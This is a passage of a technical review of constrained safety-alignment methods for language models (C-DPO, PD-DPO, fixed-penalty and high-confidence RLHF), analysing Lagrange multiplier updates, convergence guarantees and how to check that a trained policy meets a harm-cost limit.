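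#### An estimate for C-DPO

Liu and colleagues don't report a curvature, but the average test costs of three of their policies allow a rough calculation. These costs were 12.45 at $\lambda = 0$, −0.58 at 0.4 and −9.47 at 1.

| Range of $\lambda$ | Change in average cost per unit of $\lambda$ | Overshoots with steps above | Never settles with steps above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | −33 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
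| 0.4 to 1 | −15 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The right multiplier is close to the point where the two ranges meet, so steps above roughly 0.06 to 0.13 would keep $\lambda$ oscillating. With C-DPO's smaller step of 0.04, $\lambda$ should overshoot the right value slightly when it is too low and approach it smoothly when it is too high, with the error shrinking by 60% to 70% per round.

Starting from 0.5, these slopes predict multipliers of about 0.42, 0.38 and 0.38, so $\lambda$ should settle within three rounds, but the published run took longer. Three points can't show how the cost varies between them, and randomness in each round's training probably affects the cost too. If each round continued from the previous round's policy, earlier rounds would also have affected the measurements.

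The estimate also shows how far the trained policies are from the ideal ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, a curvature of 15 to 33 implies a within-prompt cost variance of only 1.5 to 3.3, while the total cost variance at $\lambda = 0.4$ was about 279. If the trained policies were ideal, about 99% of that total would have to come from differences between prompts, which seems unlikely for a model that samples answers at temperature 1. The measured slope is therefore a better guide to C-DPO's step size than the variance formula.

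### A worked example with two responses

Suppose one prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. Response A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, and response B has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. Let $\beta$ be 1, the cost limit 0 and the step size 0.1.

A's lead in the combined score is $2 - 4\lambda$, so the ideal policy chooses A with probability $p = \sigma(2-4\lambda)$. The average cost is $3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1$, which equals the limit when $p = 0.25$. Solving $\sigma(2-4\lambda) = 0.25$ gives $\lambda^* = (2+\log 3)/4$, or about 0.775.

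If every round finds the ideal policy exactly, the updates go as follows:

| Round | $\lambda$ | Probability of A | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 0.252 | 0.73 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.56 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.566 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.640 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.755 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Limit | 0.775 | 0.25 | 0 |

Near the end, the variance of the cost is $16 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 3$, so each round removes about 30% of the remaining error. Any step size below two thirds would also converge near $\lambda^*$.

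Now suppose C-DPO's hard labels replace the exact solution and training fits them completely. The pair's flip point is 0.5. Below it A always wins, so the trained policy always gives A, at a cost of 3. Above it the policy always gives B, at a cost of −1. Starting from 0.45, the multiplier goes around in a circle:

| $\lambda$ | Response the policy gives | Average cost | Next $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
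| 0.45 | A | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | B | −1 | 0.65 |
| 0.65 | B | −1 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | B | −1 | 0.45 |

The average cost over the cycle is exactly zero because $\lambda$ returns to its starting value, so the updates cancel. Together, the four policies also produce A a quarter of the time, as the right policy does. But no single round gives that policy. One round gives a policy that is far too harmful, and the other three give a policy with a reward of 0, when an average reward of 0.5 is possible within the limit. Guarantees that hold only on average over the rounds can likewise be met without any single round giving the right policy.

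Averaging the multiplier doesn't help either. Its average over the cycle is 0.6, and training at 0.6 produces the policy that always gives B. A smaller step only narrows the range over which $\lambda$ cycles. With a step of 0.01, $\lambda$ can cycle through 0.495, 0.525, 0.515 and 0.505, but the policy still switches completely between A and B. Soft labels do help. If training fits them exactly, it finds the ideal policy in each round, and $\lambda$ converges to 0.775.

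C-DPO's real runs should be much smoother than this. The labels of the 15,000 pairs flip at many different values of $\lambda$, so a small change in $\lambda$ reverses only a few of them, and training stops long before the model fits them all completely. The same mechanism could still make $\lambda$ oscillate slightly around the right value, which would be hard to distinguish from noise.

### PD-DPO's adaptive multiplier

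Du and colleagues report that during the 20 training steps of PD-DPO's adaptive version, $\lambda$ rose at first because the policy's cost exceeded the limit, then fell once the cost dropped below it. The update rule should produce this behavior, but 20 steps are too few to show whether $\lambda$ would have settled.

These settings allow $\lambda$ to change by a very large amount in one update. The step size is 0.5, applied to $\log\lambda$. Under plain gradient descent, an average cost 1 above the limit would raise $\lambda$ from its starting value of 2 to 5.4 in one update, and an average cost 1.6 above the limit would raise it to 9.9, just below its maximum of 10. Because the average is over at most 128 responses, sampling error alone could plausibly cause changes this large.

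The scores at cost limits of 1.495 and 1.5, mentioned earlier, belong to a test of four limits:

| Cost limit | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

A looser limit makes answers both more helpful and more harmful, as expected, but the effect is strangely large. Raising the limit by 0.2 raised the average cost by 8.1 and the average reward by 14. The cost model that scored the answers may use a different scale from the one that controlled $\lambda$, but the scales would have to differ about fortyfold to explain the increase in cost.

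These scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's main comparison, where Du and colleagues describe the adaptive version as significantly better than both PD-DPO at a fixed $\lambda$ of 2 and P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO. They use a limit of 1.495, which they say gives a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. In the table above, that limit gives a model that is unsafe on average and very unhelpful. On the same test set and with the same scoring models, PD-DPO at a fixed $\lambda$ of 3 had an average cost of −10.60 and an average reward of 0.14, both much better than the adaptive model's scores.

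The two sets of results may come from different training runs, or one may contain an error. Until someone explains the difference, the table is weak evidence about how sensitive the method is to the limit, and the main comparison is weak evidence that adapting $\lambda$ helps.

### Using a fixed penalty instead

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue for dropping the multiplier update. They object that methods with a changing multiplier guarantee safety only on average over the training iterations, and that averaging the parameters of a large model isn't feasible. The cycle in the two-response example is a simple case of this problem.

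A fixed multiplier in the ordinary Lagrangian would not solve it, because the Lagrangian continues to reward lower cost after the policy has met the limit. In the example, fixing $\lambda$ at 2 reduces the probability of A to about 0.2%, far below the 25% that the limit allows. Pandit and colleagues therefore penalize only the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c]-C_{\text{limit}}\big).$$

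With this penalty and $\lambda = 2$, the best policy in the example gives A 25% of the time. Raising the probability of A to 25% improves the objective without any penalty, but beyond that the penalty outweighs the gain. The result is the same for every $\lambda$ above 0.775, so the user needs only an upper bound on the right multiplier. The bound used for clipping would be high enough, since it is about 1.06 when $\bar\pi$ is the policy that always gives B.

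Pandit and colleagues prove a more general but weaker result for the objective without the KL term. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the policy that maximizes this objective exceeds the cost limit by at most $\varepsilon$, and its reward is at least as high as that of the best policy within the limit. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a nonnegative average reward. Without that assumption, $\lambda$ must be at least $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. With rewards up to 10 and a permitted excess of 0.1, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 100 with the assumption and 200 without it. In practice, they choose a moderate value by experiment. The guarantee applies to the exact solution and its average cost, so individual answers can still be unsafe despite the word "certifiable".

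#### What the experiments found

The method also replaces the cost model with a classifier that gives each answer a probability of being unsafe. To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained four policies with PPO and asked people to judge the policies' answers to prompts from the researchers' own test collection, which includes jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

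| Cost model | Training objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF's | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe answers by about 6 percentage points with Safe RLHF's cost model and by 18 with the new classifier. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty helped in this setup. It doesn't show that a changing multiplier is the problem, because a fixed penalty can also be stricter than the multiplier it replaces.

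Pandit and colleagues' test of different penalty weights has the same difficulty. When $\lambda$ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. When they fixed $\lambda$ at 30, their cost model rated all answers as safe, but many scored low on helpfulness. They attribute the unsafe answers partly to the instability of changing multipliers. But the fixed $\lambda$ was also at least three times as high as the varying one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fixing $\lambda$ from the effect of raising it.

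The loss of helpfulness at 30 may come from overshooting the limit. A large $\lambda$ makes each correction large, so training can push the policy well below the limit before the penalty switches off. With exact optimization, a penalty that applies only above the limit should not make the policy more cautious than the limit requires, however large $\lambda$ is.

That problem would be worse in C-DPO. PPO changes the policy in small steps and can switch the penalty on and off as the cost crosses the limit. C-DPO trains a policy on a whole relabeled dataset before it measures the cost again. With a fixed penalty of 30, C-DPO would label the pairs almost entirely by cost after a round above the limit and entirely by reward after a round below it. The policies would alternate between favoring low cost and favoring high reward, much as they do in the two-response cycle. Pandit and colleagues leave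 a DPO-style version to future work.

They also acknowledge that the right $\lambda$ depends on the task and that someone has to choose it by hand. As a next step, they suggest an adaptive rule that is stable and keeps the guarantees of the fixed penalty.

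## What has been proved about convergence

Liu and colleagues prove results about the separate steps of C-DPO, but not about the loop as a whole. They show that minimizing the dual function solves the constrained problem, that the DPO loss has the right minimum at a fixed $\lambda$, and that the slope of the dual function is the cost limit minus the average cost. They don't show how fast $\lambda$ approaches the right value, and they give no guarantee for the policy the algorithm returns. Other researchers have since proved some of the missing results, but under assumptions that C-DPO's actual training doesn't meet.

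### Strong duality and its proof

The search for $\lambda$ relies on strong duality. The proof needs a concave objective, a convex set of permitted policies, and at least one policy strictly below the cost limit.

To show concavity, Liu and colleagues treat the probabilities of the possible responses to a prompt, $p_1, \dots, p_n$, as separate variables. The objective for that prompt is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\left(r_i - \beta\log\frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

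The objective's second derivative with respect to $p_i$ is $-\beta/p_i$, and the mixed second derivatives are zero, so the objective is strictly concave. The average cost is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the policies within the cost limit form a convex set. This step is only implicit in the proof.

This argument treats the response probabilities as the variables, but training changes network weights. In the two-response example from the previous section, suppose a network has one weight $\theta$ and gives response A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. At $\lambda = 0$, the objective curves upward at $\theta = -2$, so it is not concave in the weight.

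Duality still holds for that network, because it can represent every probability strictly between 0 and 1. It can fail for a network that represents fewer policies. Suppose a network has only two possible policies. One always gives A, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, and the other always gives B, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. The KL penalty is the same for both, so it can be left out. With a cost limit of zero, only B is permitted, so the best permitted reward is 0. The dual function is the larger of $2 - 3\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Its minimum is 0.5, at $\lambda = 0.5$, so no multiplier can bring it down to the best permitted reward. In that example, hard labels restrict the policy in the same way, which is why $\lambda$ cycles around 0.5.

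#### The missing strictness

Slater's condition requires a policy whose average cost is strictly below the limit. As printed in the C-DPO paper, it requires a policy whose average cost is at most $\varepsilon$ above the limit, for some positive $\varepsilon$. Any policy with a finite cost satisfies this if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. The accompanying text describes a strictly feasible policy, so the authors almost certainly meant at least $\varepsilon$ below the limit.

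If every response has a cost at least 1 above the limit, no policy is permitted, yet the printed condition holds. The dual function then decreases without bound as $\lambda$ rises. A less obvious failure occurs when the safest response has a cost exactly at the limit and all others have higher costs. A policy that always gives the safest response is permitted, but at any finite $\lambda$ the ideal policy still gives the others some probability. Its average cost therefore stays above the limit, and $\lambda$ keeps rising.

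A model that refuses harmful requests should satisfy Slater's condition. Latham and Moharrami show how to check this when each prompt has a limited list of candidate responses. For each prompt, a program picks the candidate that scores best on the constraint, and it then averages those scores. The condition holds if the average exceeds the required level by more than the possible error in the scores.

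### Convergence when every round is exact

Huang and colleagues assume strict feasibility correctly and prove three properties of the dual function:

- It is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum.
- It is smooth, which means that its slope changes at a limited rate and a small enough step never overshoots badly.
- It is locally strongly convex. Near the right multiplier $\lambda^*$, its curvature stays above a positive minimum, so the bottom is a bowl instead of a flat valley.

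With a single constraint, local strong convexity requires only that some prompts have responses that differ in cost. The right multiplier is then unique.

From these properties, Huang and colleagues derive a rate for projected gradient descent, which clips $\lambda$ at zero. Starting from $\lambda_0$, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of $\lambda^*$ after a number of steps of order

$$\frac{G}{\mu}\left(\max\Big(\log\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon},\,0\Big) + \frac{(\lambda_0-\lambda^*)^2}{\tau^2}\right).$$

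Here $G$ is the largest absolute safety score, and $\tau$ is the distance from $\lambda^*$ within which the curvature is at least $\mu/\beta$. The last term accounts for the steps needed to get within $\tau$ of $\lambda^*$. After that, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the error, so each additional decimal place of accuracy takes about the same number of steps.

The factor $G$ should probably be $G^2$, for the reason given in the previous section. Latham and Moharrami's own derivation supports this correction because they bound the curvature by $B^2/\beta$ for scores between $-B$ and $B$. The correction increases the number of steps but does not change the form of the rate.

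The theorem assumes that every step uses the exact slope of the dual function, which requires the ideal policy for the current $\lambda$. MoCAN estimates that slope from stored responses, but for the theorem to apply to C-DPO, it would have to find the ideal policy in every round, measure that policy's average cost without error, clip $\lambda$ at zero, and use a small enough step.

#### A guarantee for the last round

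Under the same assumption of exact rounds, Latham and Moharrami bound the excess cost of the last policy without assuming strong convexity. They start at $\lambda = 0$ and use a step of $1/L$, where $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature. With such a step, $\lambda$ rises toward the right value and never passes it. After $T$ updates, the last policy exceeds the limit by at most

$$\varepsilon_c + \frac{LR}{T+1},$$

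where $\varepsilon_c$ bounds the error in the learned constraint score and $R$ is the highest value that $\lambda$ may take. With $L = 33$, the steepest slope estimated for C-DPO, and $R = 1$, the second term is 2.2 after 14 updates.

The analysis also covers bisection, which needs no step size. Bisection keeps an interval for $\lambda$ whose lower end gives a policy that is too harmful and whose upper end gives one that is safe enough. It tests the midpoint, keeps the half where the policy changes from too harmful to safe enough, and returns the policy at the upper end when it stops. To allow for errors in the scores, it tightens the limit by $\varepsilon_c$. With high probability, the returned policy then meets the original limit, and each test halves the reward lost to stopping early.

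Bisection would suit C-DPO's small number of rounds because fifteen tests would narrow an interval from 0 to 1 to a width of about 0.00003. But C-DPO's cost estimates are noisy, and a wrong sign in one test could make bisection discard the half of the interval that contains the right multiplier.

The statistical part of Latham and Moharrami's bounds is much weaker than the optimization part. Latham and Moharrami assume that scores are linear in known features of the text, and their error bound grows roughly as $e^{2B}$, where $B$ bounds the parameter norm. In their experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, the largest fitted parameter norm was about 116, which makes this factor more than $10^{100}$. The resulting bound is weaker than the trivial one, which is that the error can't exceed the range of the scores.

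In the experiment, with two candidate responses per prompt, the algorithm reduced the estimated shortfall on the constraint from 0.239 to 0.0006 on the training prompts. But the experiment used a heuristic step size and the average of all the multipliers, so it didn't test the theorem about the last round.

### PD-DPO's guarantee, term by term

Du and colleagues analyze a complete loop, including the errors from learning scores and estimating cost. Their algorithm runs $K$ rounds and returns one of the $K$ policies, chosen at random with equal probability. Let $f$ be the objective (reward minus the KL penalty), $C_{\max}$ the largest absolute cost, $\lambda_1$ the starting multiplier and $\rho$ a known upper bound on the right multiplier. With a cost limit of zero, and with the second bound simplified, Theorem 4.2 states that with high probability

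$$f(\pi^*) - f(\pi_{\text{out}}) = O\!\left(\frac{\lambda_1 C_{\max}}{\sqrt K} + E\right),$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{out}}}[c] = O\!\left(\frac{2\,C_{\max}}{\sqrt K}\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\rho} + \frac{2\rho}{\lambda_1} - 2\right) + \frac{E}{\rho}\right).$$

The term $E$ consists of the errors that more rounds alone do not remove. In the table, $N$ is the number of responses sampled per round, $M$ is the number of human judgments of each response, $S$ is the number of possible prompt-response pairs, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. $W$ depends on $C_{\max}$.

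| Source of error in $E$ | Size | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling responses to estimate cost | $\rho\, C_{\max}\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)/N}$ | More responses per round |
| Noisy safety judgments | $\rho\, W\sqrt{\log(SNK/\delta)/M}$ | More judgments per response |
| Learning cost from comparisons | $\rho\,\alpha(C_{\max})$ times a coverage measure | Harmlessness comparisons that cover the relevant responses |
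| Learning reward from comparisons | $\alpha(R_{\max})$ times a coverage measure | Helpfulness comparisons that cover the relevant responses |

The relevant responses are those that the best policy gives and those that the trained policies give. The function $\alpha(z)$ grows roughly as $e^{z}\sqrt{S}$.

#### The error from the number of rounds

Halving an error of order $1/\sqrt K$ takes four times as many rounds. Suppose costs go up to 20, $\rho$ is 1, and the run uses C-DPO's starting value of 0.5 and 15 rounds. If the constants hidden by the $O$ are one, the rounds term allows a loss of 2.6 in the objective and an excess cost of 26, which is more than the highest possible cost. Lowering the bound on excess cost to 0.5 would take 40,000 rounds. The best starting value, about $1.4\rho$, lowers the bound after 15 rounds to 8.6. These are worst-case bounds, and a real run can converge much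 faster.

#### Coverage in a tabular setting

The analysis is tabular, meaning that each prompt-response pair has its own unknown score. Comparisons involving one response therefore provide no information about another that is worded slightly differently. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single prompt has more than $10^{2300}$ possible responses of 512 tokens.

For a response that appears in no comparison, the coverage measure is $1/\sqrt\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a positive regularization parameter. Since $\alpha(C_{\max})$ is at least $\sqrt\gamma\,C_{\max}$, its product with the coverage measure is at least $C_{\max}$ for every $\gamma$. So if the trained policies mostly generate new responses, as language models do, the theorem's bound on the excess cost is about $C_{\max}$ or larger, which is uninformative because no cost is higher than $C_{\max}$.

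The theorem is therefore best read as a proof that the procedure is sound for small problems with well-covered data. Training a neural network works because the network can apply what it learns from one response to similar ones, but the theorem doesn't model this. Du and colleagues leave the extension to network parameters for future work and note that it may make the problem non-convex.

Their result avoids two limitations of other guarantees. The bound for SACPO, the stepwise method with a preset multiplier, includes the distance between that multiplier and the right one, which could be arbitrarily large. Huang and colleagues' bound on the harm from score errors assumes that the true best policy also meets the constraint under the estimated scores, which is hard to verify.

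#### A random policy instead of the last one

The guarantee holds for the average over all $K$ policies, not for the last policy. The four-round cycle in the two-response example would satisfy the bound on cost, but a developer who picks one of its policies at random has a one-in-four chance of getting the one that always gives A.

A developer could instead keep all the policies and pick one at random for each response. The average cost would then equal the average cost over the rounds, and the objective, because it is concave, would be at least as high as its average over the rounds. C-DPO's LoRA adapters are small, so storing 15 policies would take little space. In the example, though, a quarter of the responses would still come from the harmful policy.

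The theorem does not cover the models that Du and colleagues tested, because each was trained either with a fixed $\lambda$ or with the adaptive version's practical shortcuts. All of them were also trained without the limits on implied scores that the theoretical algorithm enforces.

#### The online version

Du and colleagues propose a version that collects new comparisons in every round to remove the dependence on existing data. It adds to the loss an exploration bonus that is large for responses the data covers poorly. The program subtracts this bonus from the log-ratio of the winning response, so the policy has to give that response a higher probability to reach the same loss. The policy then produces more of the poorly covered responses, and annotators compare them.

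Theorem 5.1 replaces the coverage terms with one that shrinks as $\sqrt{S/K}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The starting data no longer matters, but the number of rounds must be large compared with the number of possible prompt-response pairs. That might be feasible for a short list of candidate answers but is impossible for free text.

### Why the last round may not converge

The dual-function theorems assume that the policy fully adapts to each $\lambda$. Methods such as Safe RLHF update $\lambda$ after only a small change to the policy, so the policy lags behind $\lambda$ and can oscillate. A high $\lambda$ makes the policy safer, but $\lambda$ is still high when the policy reaches the safety limit, so the policy becomes safer than necessary. $\lambda$ then falls too far before the policy catches up.

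*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, by Li, Ju and Shroff, illustrates this with a simple problem. With one number on each side, one player chooses $x$ to maximize $xy$, the other chooses $y$ to minimize it, and the solution is $x = y = 0$. If both take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha x_t,$$

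then

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\alpha^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The point spirals outward, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ its distance from the solution grows 2.7-fold in 200 steps. But the average of those 200 points is at most a fifth as far from the solution as the starting point, so a guarantee for the average can hold even when the last round keeps getting worse.

The KL penalty dampens this motion in constrained alignment, but not always enough for the updates to converge. Li and colleagues give an example with two responses. The constraint limits the probability of the more rewarding response to 0.3, which is also its probability under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.05$ and step sizes of 0.6 for both the policy and $\lambda$, the standard updates oscillate and do not converge.

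The failure depends on these settings. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that simultaneous updates would converge if the step for $\lambda$ were below about 0.24. The updates would also converge with a step of 0.6 if each update of $\lambda$ used the cost of the newly updated policy.

C-DPO uses the new policy's cost and trains the policy for many steps before each update of $\lambda$. Li and colleagues still group it with Safe RLHF and PD-DPO as a method that takes a limited number of policy steps and lacks a last-round guarantee. This grouping is consistent with what Liu and colleagues have proved, but it may overstate the risk of oscillation. If each round restarts from the reference policy and trains fully, the policy depends only on the current $\lambda$ and can't lag behind it. Oscillation would then come from a step that is too large, noise, or the jumps caused by hard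 labels.

#### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues address this by anticipating the next change. In each round, they first take a trial step for the policy and $\lambda$, then return to the starting point and take the actual step using the trial values. In their experiments, they simplify this for the multiplier by replacing the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. If the average cost was 3 above the limit in the last round and is 2 above it now, the update uses an excess of 1, so $\lambda$ grows more slowly before the policy reaches the limit.

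Theorem 3.4 shows that the policy and $\lambda$ from the last round converge to the solution when policies are treated as arbitrary distributions. The KL divergence from the best policy plus the squared error in $\lambda$ shrinks at least geometrically. The theorem assumes exact updates, bounded scores, a strictly feasible policy, and a reference policy that gives every possible response at least some minimum probability.

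The result is weaker for neural networks, where the last round only reaches a neighborhood of the best policy the network can represent. If $q < 1$ is the factor by which the distance shrinks per round and $e$ is the error term from inexact updates, the bound on the remaining distance approaches $2e/(1-q)$, which is $200e$ when $q = 0.99$. The error term also depends on the minimum probability of a response, which is below $10^{-2300}$ for free text.

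In an experiment with PPO on Alpaca-7B, optimistic updates produced a policy that met the safety constraint, while standard updates ended with worse safety. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the experiment supports the claim that optimism adds stability but doesn't show how much it helps at ordinary settings.

### The gap that network parameters introduce

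Even a perfect search for $\lambda$ does not remove the difference between the ideal policy and the best policy a network can represent. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the parameterization gap, measured by $\nu$. It shows that the resulting duality gap is of order $\nu$ and the error in the multiplier is of order $\sqrt\nu$.

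A simplified argument explains both results. Suppose that for every policy, the network can represent one whose objective and average cost are each within $\nu$ of that policy's. Then, for any $\lambda$, the highest Lagrangian value the network can reach is at most $(1+\lambda)\nu$ below the highest value over all policies. If $\tilde\lambda$ minimizes the network's dual function, its minimum value is at most $(1+\tilde\lambda)\nu$ below the best value of the original problem.

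This also means that the ideal dual function at $\tilde\lambda$ is at most $(1+\tilde\lambda)\nu$ above its minimum. If its curvature is at least $m$, then

$$|\tilde\lambda - \lambda^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{2(1+\tilde\lambda)\,\nu}{m}}.$$

With $\nu = 0.1$, $m = 20$ and $\tilde\lambda = 0.4$, the multiplier could be off by up to 0.12. Reducing $\nu$ a hundredfold would reduce this bound only about tenfold. The network may require a different multiplier to meet the limit, so the difference isn't necessarily a mistake. A multiplier computed for ideal policies, as in MoCAN, may therefore not be exactly right for the network.

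These bounds describe what a network can represent, but they don't guarantee that training will reach it. DPO on a fixed set of hard-labeled pairs can stop far from the network's best policy, even if $\nu$ is tiny.

### Checking the theory against C-DPO's results

Liu and colleagues' test results provide a partial check on a prediction of the dual theory. If the trained policies were ideal, the slopes of −15 to −33 estimated in the previous section would mean that the costs of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of only about 1.2 to 1.8. The standard deviation over all responses at $\lambda = 0.4$ was 16.7.

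A similar result holds for reward. As the weight on reward rises from zero to one, the ideal policy moves from the reference policy to the best policy at $\lambda = 0$, and the average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's within-prompt variance divided by $\beta$. In the tests, training on reward alone raised the average reward by 4.4. This implies an average within-prompt standard deviation of about 0.7, compared with an overall standard deviation of 6 to 7.

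There are two possible explanations. The trained policies may be close to ideal and give answers of almost the same cost to any given prompt, which is conceivable because a small $\beta$ makes the ideal policy concentrate on the responses with the highest combined scores. Alternatively, answers to the same prompt may still vary widely in cost, and the trained policies may change with $\lambda$ much less than ideal ones would.

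The second explanation seems more likely, though this is an inference from averages. Training on reward alone reduced the overall spread of costs only from 19.7 to 18.6. If even a tenth of the cost variance at $\lambda = 0.4$ lies within prompts, the slope for ideal policies at that point would be about −280, roughly 8 to 19 times as steep as the measured slopes. Limited training and hard labels could each explain why the measured slopes are so much shallower.

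A weak response may have helped C-DPO converge. With a slope of −280, any step size above about 0.007 would keep $\lambda$ oscillating, and C-DPO used a step size of 0.04. More exact training might therefore require a smaller step. Liu and colleagues generated five answers to each of 2,000 test prompts. Comparing the costs of the five answers to each prompt would show which explanation is right.

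## Choosing the final policy and checking that it meets the constraint

After the last round, C-DPO returns the saved policy with the highest average reward among those that met the cost limit. This policy may come from an earlier round. Liu and colleagues found the best policy around rounds 8 and 9 of 15.

The paper doesn't specify what the algorithm should return if no policy meets the limit. Its selection rule also ranks policies by reward alone, although the constrained problem maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rule prefers a policy with 0.2 more reward and 3 more units of KL divergence, even though that policy is worse under the objective. An implementation could correct this with little extra computation by estimating the KL divergence from the average log-ratio of the responses it has already generated.

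### The bias in picking the best of 15

Each average comes from a sample, so picking the best of 15 favors policies with lucky samples. The effect on reward is small. At $\lambda = 0.4$ the rewards had a standard deviation of 5.59, so a round's average over 4,000 responses has a standard error of 0.09 to 0.18. If all 15 policies were equally helpful, the highest average would overstate the true reward by about 1.7 standard errors, or 0.15 to 0.31 points.

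The effect on cost is more serious because a policy that exceeds the limit can pass by chance. If five of the 15 policies have true average costs 0.3 above the limit, each has a 13% to 29% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is between 50% and 81%. The rule also tends to select such a policy over a safer one, since policies with higher costs usually have higher rewards. In the published tests, each extra unit of average cost came with about 0.15 more points of reward.

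These probabilities assume that the errors in different rounds are independent. If every round used the same 1,000 prompts, the policies would more often pass or fail together.

### Fresh prompts, margins and confidence bounds

The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen policy again on prompts that weren't used for training or selection. Luck in the earlier measurement doesn't affect the new average. Liu and colleagues do roughly this in their final test, which uses five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts.

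An average just below the limit can still be a matter of chance, so a stricter test uses an upper confidence bound. With one response to each of $m$ fresh prompts, an average cost $\hat c$ and a standard deviation $s$, the policy passes if

$$\hat c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m} \le C_{\text{limit}}.$$

Here $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t-distribution, about 1.65 for a permitted error probability $\delta$ of 5% and a large sample. By this standard, C-DPO's test average of −0.58 is good but not conclusive evidence that the policy meets the constraint. The upper bound is −0.31 if the five responses to each prompt are independent, and 0.03, just over the limit, if they always have the same cost.

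Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build their method, HC-RLHF, around such a test. It sets some prompts aside, trains one candidate policy on the rest, and tests the candidate on the reserved prompts. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model. (The printed algorithm compares the cost with zero even when the limit is lower, but the accompanying definition subtracts the limit first.)

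The method can return an unsafe policy only if the bound falls below the true average cost, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This guarantee covers one test of one candidate, so C-DPO chooses a policy first and tests only that one. If it tested all 15 policies and accepted any that passed, it would have to divide $\delta$ by 15, which would widen the margin by raising the multiplier on the standard error from about 1.65 to 2.71.

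A policy trained to have an average cost exactly at the limit would fail this test 95% of the time, so training has to target a lower average. With 4,000 fresh prompts and C-DPO's standard deviation of 16.70, a policy needs a true average cost about 0.8 below the limit to pass 90% of the time. At 0.15 points of reward per unit of cost, that margin lowers reward by only about 0.1 points.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would occur only about 4% of the time, so the result is consistent with the guarantee. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It also applies only to the cost model's scores. The HC-RLHF cost model was trained only on comparisons, which do not determine the zero point of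 its scores.

A margin can also be applied to the multiplier. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model's weights unchanged and use $r - \lambda c$ to choose among several sampled responses. In case the calibration prompts don't match real ones well, they suggest recomputing $\lambda$ on many random resamples of the calibration prompts and using a high value from the results. They don't analyze this rule theoretically. The rule would be practical for C-DPO only with the reweighted estimate of the dual function, because otherwise each resample would require another full training run.

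### What an average of −0.58 permits

With an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70, the responses can still include many unsafe ones. If the costs were normally distributed, about 49% of the responses would score as unsafe, compared with 75% for the model trained on reward alone and 22% for the policy at $\lambda = 1$. With the standard deviation at $\lambda = 1$, the average cost would have to be about −20 to bring the share down to 5%.

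The real distribution isn't normal. A model that refuses some harmful requests and complies with others probably produces one cluster of low costs and another of high ones. The average and standard deviation would be about the same as C-DPO's if 30% of responses had a cost of 25 and the rest −11.5, or if 60% had a cost of 13 and the rest −21. Readers therefore can't work out the share of unsafe responses from the two published numbers, but Liu and colleagues could have reported it directly from the same scores.

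One measured result is close to the normal estimate. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) started from a fine-tuned model whose average cost was near zero, and only 55% of its responses scored as safe.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy at $\lambda = 0.4$ gives more harmful responses than the one at $\lambda = 1$. In one of their published samples, the policy at $\lambda = 0.4$ complied with a request for help with a crime, while the one at $\lambda = 1$ described how to do something similar legally. The policy at $\lambda = 0.4$ is still the correct solution to the problem as posed, because very safe responses elsewhere offset the harmful ones.

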